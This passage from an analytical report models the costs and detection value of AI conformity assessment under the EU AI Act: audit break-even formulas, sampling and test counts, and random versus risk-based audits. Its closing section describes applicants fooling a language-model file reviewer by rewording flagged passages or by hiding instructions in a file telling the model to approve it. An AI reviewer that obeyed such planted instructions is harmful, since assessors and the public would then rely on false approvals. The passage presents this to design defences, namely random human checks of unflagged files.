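Companies' own estimates are higher still. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the Act, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts a company's annual cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. The association has reason to stress the burden, and the Commission had reason to play it down when it proposed the law. Nobody can yet check these estimates against actual costs, because no provider has had to complete either of the Act's assessment procedures.

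The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system even if they assess themselves, so the cost of setting one up comes from the Act as a whole rather than from outside assessment. Using an outside assessor (a notified body) adds its fees, the staff time spent answering its questions, and any delay to the launch.

Unclear criteria also raise costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that, with harmonised standards, providers of high-risk AI would face combined costs of up to €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It estimates that without them these costs would be 34% higher, or €68–204 million more a year.

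The 34% comes from a small set of survey answers. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% couldn't give a figure. Taking 80% for the first group and the midpoint for the next two gives 34%, but only if the 40% who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%. The survey is good evidence that companies expect missing standards to be expensive, but it only weakly supports any particular figure.

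### Where the figure of €23,850 to €40,400 comes from

A recently circulated cost range is €23,850–40,400 per high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes it to the Commission but doesn't name the document. Mills adds that the range applies to systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems would cost more.

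The range doesn't appear in the Commission's 2025 estimates of the Act's costs. It doesn't follow from the main 2021 figures either, since those add up to €14,000–22,500 in the first year, which is below the range. Adding nine or ten days of quality-system audit at the Commission's daily rates would bring the total close to it, but that is only a guess at how it was calculated. The range is best treated as an unconfirmed secondhand figure until someone identifies the original document. Mills describes it as the cost of compliance, so it also shouldn't be read as an assessor's fee.

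### When a deeper audit pays for itself

Suppose 100 companies each submit one AI system, and 20 of the systems have a serious fault. A document review catches 30% of the faulty ones and an audit catches 80%. For now, assume that neither fails a sound system.

| | Document review | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems caught | 6 | 16 |
| Faulty systems that pass | 14 | 4 |
| All systems that pass | 94 | 84 |
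| Chance that a system that passed is faulty | 15% | 5% |

Before any assessment, a buyer who picks a system at random has a 20% chance of getting a faulty one. That chance falls only to 15% if the system has passed the document review, but to 5% if it has passed the audit.

If the audit costs €45,000 more per system, auditing all 100 costs an extra €4.5 million and catches ten more faults. It therefore pays if the average missed fault would cost more than €450,000. In general, with *p* as the share of systems that are faulty, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> as the detection rates of the lighter and deeper assessments, and *c* as the extra cost per system, the deeper one pays when the average loss from a missed fault is greater than

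*c* / (*p* × (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)).

The result depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Faulty systems per 100 | Extra faults the audit catches | Loss per missed fault at which the audit pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | €4.5 million |
| 5 | 2.5 | €1.8 million |
| 20 | 10 | €450,000 |
| 50 | 25 | €180,000 |

By the same formula, a document review that costs €5,000 per system and catches six of the 20 faults is better than no review when a missed fault costs more than about €83,000. For losses between €83,000 and €450,000 per missed fault, the document review is the better choice, even though it misses most of the faults.

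The mammography tool described earlier missed five more cancers than its maker had reported. If each late diagnosis costs patients and hospitals €100,000, that fault costs €500,000, and the audit is just worth its price. A program that files invoices in the wrong folder might cost its users €20,000 before someone notices, and then even the document review would be too expensive.

The calculation includes everyone's losses, but the company pays for the audit and bears only some of those losses. If the mammography company expected to pay €50,000 in compensation for the missed cancers, it would choose the cheaper review, although the audit would be better for society. This is the main economic reason for a government or an insurer to require a deeper audit than companies would choose.

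The possible losses from frontier AI are so large that even an expensive audit can pay for itself by reducing risk very slightly. An AAL-2 audit might cost $600,000 more than an AAL-1 audit. That extra spending would break even if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.06 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, though, so the formula can be used to show that such an audit is affordable but not that it works.

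The example also assumes that companies fix every fault the assessor finds, at no cost. A company that ignores the finding or finds another assessor will do as much harm as before.

### Adding false fails

A deeper audit can also fail sound systems. Suppose it wrongly fails four of the 80 sound ones, and the company behind each loses €100,000 while it appeals or repeats its tests. That adds €400,000 to the cost of the audits and raises the break-even loss from €450,000 to €490,000. If each company instead loses a contract worth €1 million, the break-even loss rises to €850,000.

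An inaccurate auditor could therefore make a deep assessment a bad investment even if it caught 80% of the faults. The AI auditor described earlier that reported problems in most of the clean medical models would be very expensive to use if every model it flagged failed automatically.

Some false fails result from poor paperwork. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025), which accompanies a proposal to simplify the EU's medical device rules, reports that notified bodies often receive incomplete applications and send them back several times. The Commission proposes that manufacturers and notified bodies discuss what an application needs before the manufacturer submits it. It estimates that this would save about €70–101 million a year, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how many companies would use the discussions and how much each would save.

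An AI company might learn in such a discussion that it needs separate test results for older patients, and collect them before it applies. The assessor should explain what evidence is missing but leave the company to design the fix.

### Adding deliberate concealment

The detection rates in the example apply to companies that make honest mistakes. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 companies with faulty systems know about the fault and hide it. The document review still catches three of the ten honest mistakes but none of the hidden faults. The audit catches eight of the honest mistakes and two of the hidden faults.

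Under these assumptions, 17 faulty systems pass the document review and 10 pass the audit. The audit catches only seven more than the review, so it pays only if a missed fault costs more than about €643,000. Concealment makes a pass less reliable at both levels and makes the ordinary audit worse value for money.

One response is to pay for a much longer investigation. If spending another €45,000 per system let the auditor catch eight of the ten hidden faults instead of two, each of the six extra faults would cost €750,000 to find. That could be worthwhile for breast implants or frontier AI, but probably not for most office software.

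Adding the right check is often better than adding more time. Comparing purchases with output, for example, could have exposed PIP. If a similar check of an AI company's computing bills took one day per system at €2,000 and exposed the same six hidden faults, it would cost €200,000 for all 100 systems, or about €33,000 per fault. Auditors are unlikely to get such a high return, but the example shows why audit days alone are a poor measure of value.

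Deterrence can make an audit more valuable than these figures show. If the prospect of an audit led five of the 20 companies to fix their faults before applying, those faults would do no harm, but they wouldn't be counted among the faults the audit caught. The heaviest polluters in Gujarat responded this way when their auditors became more honest.

### How many records to check

Assessors rarely check everything, so they need to know how likely a sample is to reveal a problem. Suppose five of a company's 100 safety records are faulty and an assessor picks ten at random. The chance that the first is sound is 95 in 100. If it is, the chance that the second is also sound is 94 in 99. Continuing this way for all ten records and multiplying the fractions gives a 58% chance that every record picked is sound, so the assessor has a 42% chance of finding at least one faulty record.

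To raise that to 95%, the assessor has to check 45 records. If each check takes an hour, the work takes almost six working days instead of just over one.

| Faulty records | Records checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 10 | 42% |
| 5 of 100 | 45 | 95% |
| 1 of 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 1 of 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 500 of 10,000 | 59 | 95% |

The last row shows that a large company doesn't need a proportionally large sample. The sample size needed depends mostly on the share of records that are faulty. A common problem shows up in a small sample even when there are 10,000 records, but an assessor looking for a single bad record has to check nearly all of them. For a rare but serious fault, such as one release without a safety test, using software to search every record for a missing entry is better than reading a sample closely.

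The sample must also be random. An assessor who lets the company pick the 45 records may see 45 good ones, as probably happened with the five implants that PIP sent for testing. The calculation further assumes that the assessor recognises every faulty record in the sample. If the assessor misses half of them, the chance of success is lower than in the table.

### How many tests to run

Similar reasoning applies to tests of a model. If a model fails in a share *f* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 300 is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. An assessor who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

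If no test fails, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If each test costs €10 to write and grade, the bill rises from €3,000 for 300 tests to €300,000. One failure among the 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could give up to 10,000 bad answers daily and stay within a 1% limit. For a medical tool that a hospital uses 50 times a year, the same limit allows at most one failure every two years on average.

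The limit also depends on two conditions that AI tests often fail to meet:

- **Independence.** If an assessor writes ten questions and rewords each of them 30 times, the model will probably handle all the versions of a question in much the same way. The 300 answers may then be worth little more than ten.
- **Representativeness.** The questions have to resemble those that real users ask. A clean result in English doesn't put a limit on failures in Bengali, and one from polite test questions doesn't put a limit on failures when a criminal is trying to get round the safeguards.

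If an attacker can try thousands of prompts and needs only one to work, the average failure rate is the wrong measure. An assessor would learn more by hiring skilled people to attack the system for a week and recording how long they take to succeed.

### What a demanding scheme does to uptake

A voluntary assessment can't find problems if nobody applies for it. Malta opened one of the first national certification schemes for AI, but it had received no applications when Cihon and colleagues studied it in 2021.

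Cihon and colleagues describe a conflict in every voluntary scheme. If an assessment is too burdensome, even companies that meet the criteria may stay away, but companies won't take it seriously unless failing has serious consequences. Greater burdens and harsher consequences can both make a scheme more trustworthy to buyers and less attractive to applicants.

Suppose a light scheme attracts 60 of the 100 companies in the example, 12 of them with faulty systems, and catches 30% of the faults, or about four. A strict scheme catches 80% but attracts only ten companies, two of them with faulty systems, so it finds at most two faults. The light scheme finds more faults, although a certificate from the strict scheme is worth more.

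Malta's scheme may have failed for reasons other than its strictness. It was new, the country's market is small, and customers may not have been asking for the certificate. If the certificate brought in no sales, a cheaper assessment would have failed too. ISO/IEC 42001 has attracted several hundred companies even though it requires days of interviews and repeated audits, likely in part because customers worldwide can recognise the certificate.

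Compulsory assessment ensures uptake but can push products off the market. The European Commission's review of the EU's medical device rules found that they had raised safety standards, but that high costs and long waits for certificates had made fewer devices available. About 90% of Europe's 38,000 device manufacturers are small or medium-sized, and fixed costs burden them most. The Commission's proposal would make notified bodies cut their fees by 50% for the smallest companies and 25% for other small ones.

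Lower fees would help, but they wouldn't reduce the company's own work, which is often the larger cost. They might also lead notified bodies to charge bigger companies more or give small ones less time. Cihon and colleagues note that compulsory programmes achieve higher compliance, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective.

### Random audits and risk-based audits

Governments could vary the level of stringency by reviewing every system's documents and auditing a random few in depth. In the original example, auditing 20 of the 100 systems would cost an extra €900,000 and catch two more faults on average. That is still €450,000 per additional fault, so random selection saves money only by finding fewer faults.

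Random audits are useful mainly because any company might be chosen. Suppose a company can save €60,000 by skipping its safety tests. With a 20% chance of an audit and an 80% chance that the audit exposes the omission, the company has a 16% chance of getting caught. A penalty above €375,000 would make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. If the chance of an audit were only 2%, the penalty would have to exceed €3.75 million.

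They also show how well the lighter review works. If auditors examined a random 20 of the 94 systems that passed the document review, they would expect to find two or three faulty ones. That would show that the review was missing faults, but they would need a larger sample to estimate reliably how many. None of the light reviews described earlier, from New York's to the FDA's, has a published check of this kind.

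An authority can choose systems at random only if it has a list of them. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the EU's registration duty for systems that companies have exempted from the high-risk rules, but the final law kept it. The Commission estimated that registration takes two and a half hours and costs a company €100, so abolishing the duty would have saved European companies at most €148,500 a year in total. At that price, a register is good value even if it leads authorities to only one serious fault a year.

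Auditors can find more faults for the same money if they know which systems are more likely to have them. Suppose 30 of the 100 systems are high-risk, such as tools that diagnose cancer, and have 14 of the 20 faults.

| Group | Systems | Faulty | Cost of auditing them all | Extra faults caught | Cost per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 30 | 14 | €1.35 million | 7 | about €193,000 |
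| Other | 70 | 6 | €3.15 million | 3 | €1.05 million |

Auditing only the high-risk group would catch 70% of the extra faults for 30% of the cost. Faults in that group would probably also do more harm, which strengthens the case for auditing it first.

But someone has to decide which systems are high-risk, and companies have a reason to describe their own as harmless. Auditing a random 10% of the systems not classified as high-risk would cost €315,000 and encourage companies to classify their systems honestly. It could also reveal a kind of risk nobody expected.

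A third option, which the Commission proposes for medical devices, is to audit only when there is a warning sign. Notified bodies now routinely check a sample of technical files and carry out unannounced audits on a fixed schedule. Under the proposal, they would review files only for a specific reason and time surprise visits according to risk. Together with lighter renewals and other changes to the assessment process, this would save manufacturers about €2.1 billion a year, mostly from ending routine file checks.

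This is reasonable for a simple product with a long safety record. But warnings can take years to reach the right people, as they did in PIP's case, and AI faults may produce even fewer warnings. The €2.1 billion counts only what manufacturers would save, without subtracting the harm from faults that the routine checks would have caught.

The best value probably comes from reviewing the documents of every AI system, deeply auditing each system that could do serious harm, and auditing a small random sample of the rest. Warning signs should lead to audits in addition to the random ones.

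### Using language models to review files

If software could review documents accurately, assessors would have more time for tests and interviews. Language models suit some of this work. One could read a 1,000-page file in minutes and flag a fairness test dated January for a scoring model dated March.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for language models that assess whether AI systems comply with regulation. Legal experts rated excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, and the benchmark compares the models' ratings with theirs. Rating these excerpts is close to what a reviewer at a notified body does when reading a file.

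A high score on such a benchmark would show that a model reads a file much as a lawyer does, but not how many faulty systems it would catch, because the lawyers also saw only the file. If a company leaves out a bad test result, the lawyer and the model may agree and both be wrong. Real files are also longer than excerpts, and the evidence of a fault may be spread over several documents.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a contest that tested a different skill, answering questions about the EU AI Act. The company regenold ran the contest and paid for all of the research. An AI assistant that knows the law well could help a small company find out which duties apply to it, but knowing that the law requires a fairness test is easier than judging whether a particular test was good enough.

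The best use of a model is probably to decide which files people should read first. Suppose 200 of 1,000 files contain a defect that a careful reader could find. If a model flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones, people who read only the flagged files will read 340 instead of 1,000 but miss 20 defective ones.

Those 20 may have something in common, because companies can run the same model on their own files before submitting them and reword each passage until the model no longer flags it. Some will fix the underlying problem, but others will only learn which words to avoid. An applicant could also hide instructions in the file telling the model to approve it.

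People should therefore also read a random sample of the files that the model did not flag. In the example, reading 100 of these 660 files would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20 defective ones. The assessors would then have read 440 files, still fewer than half, and could notice if companies had learned to fool the model.
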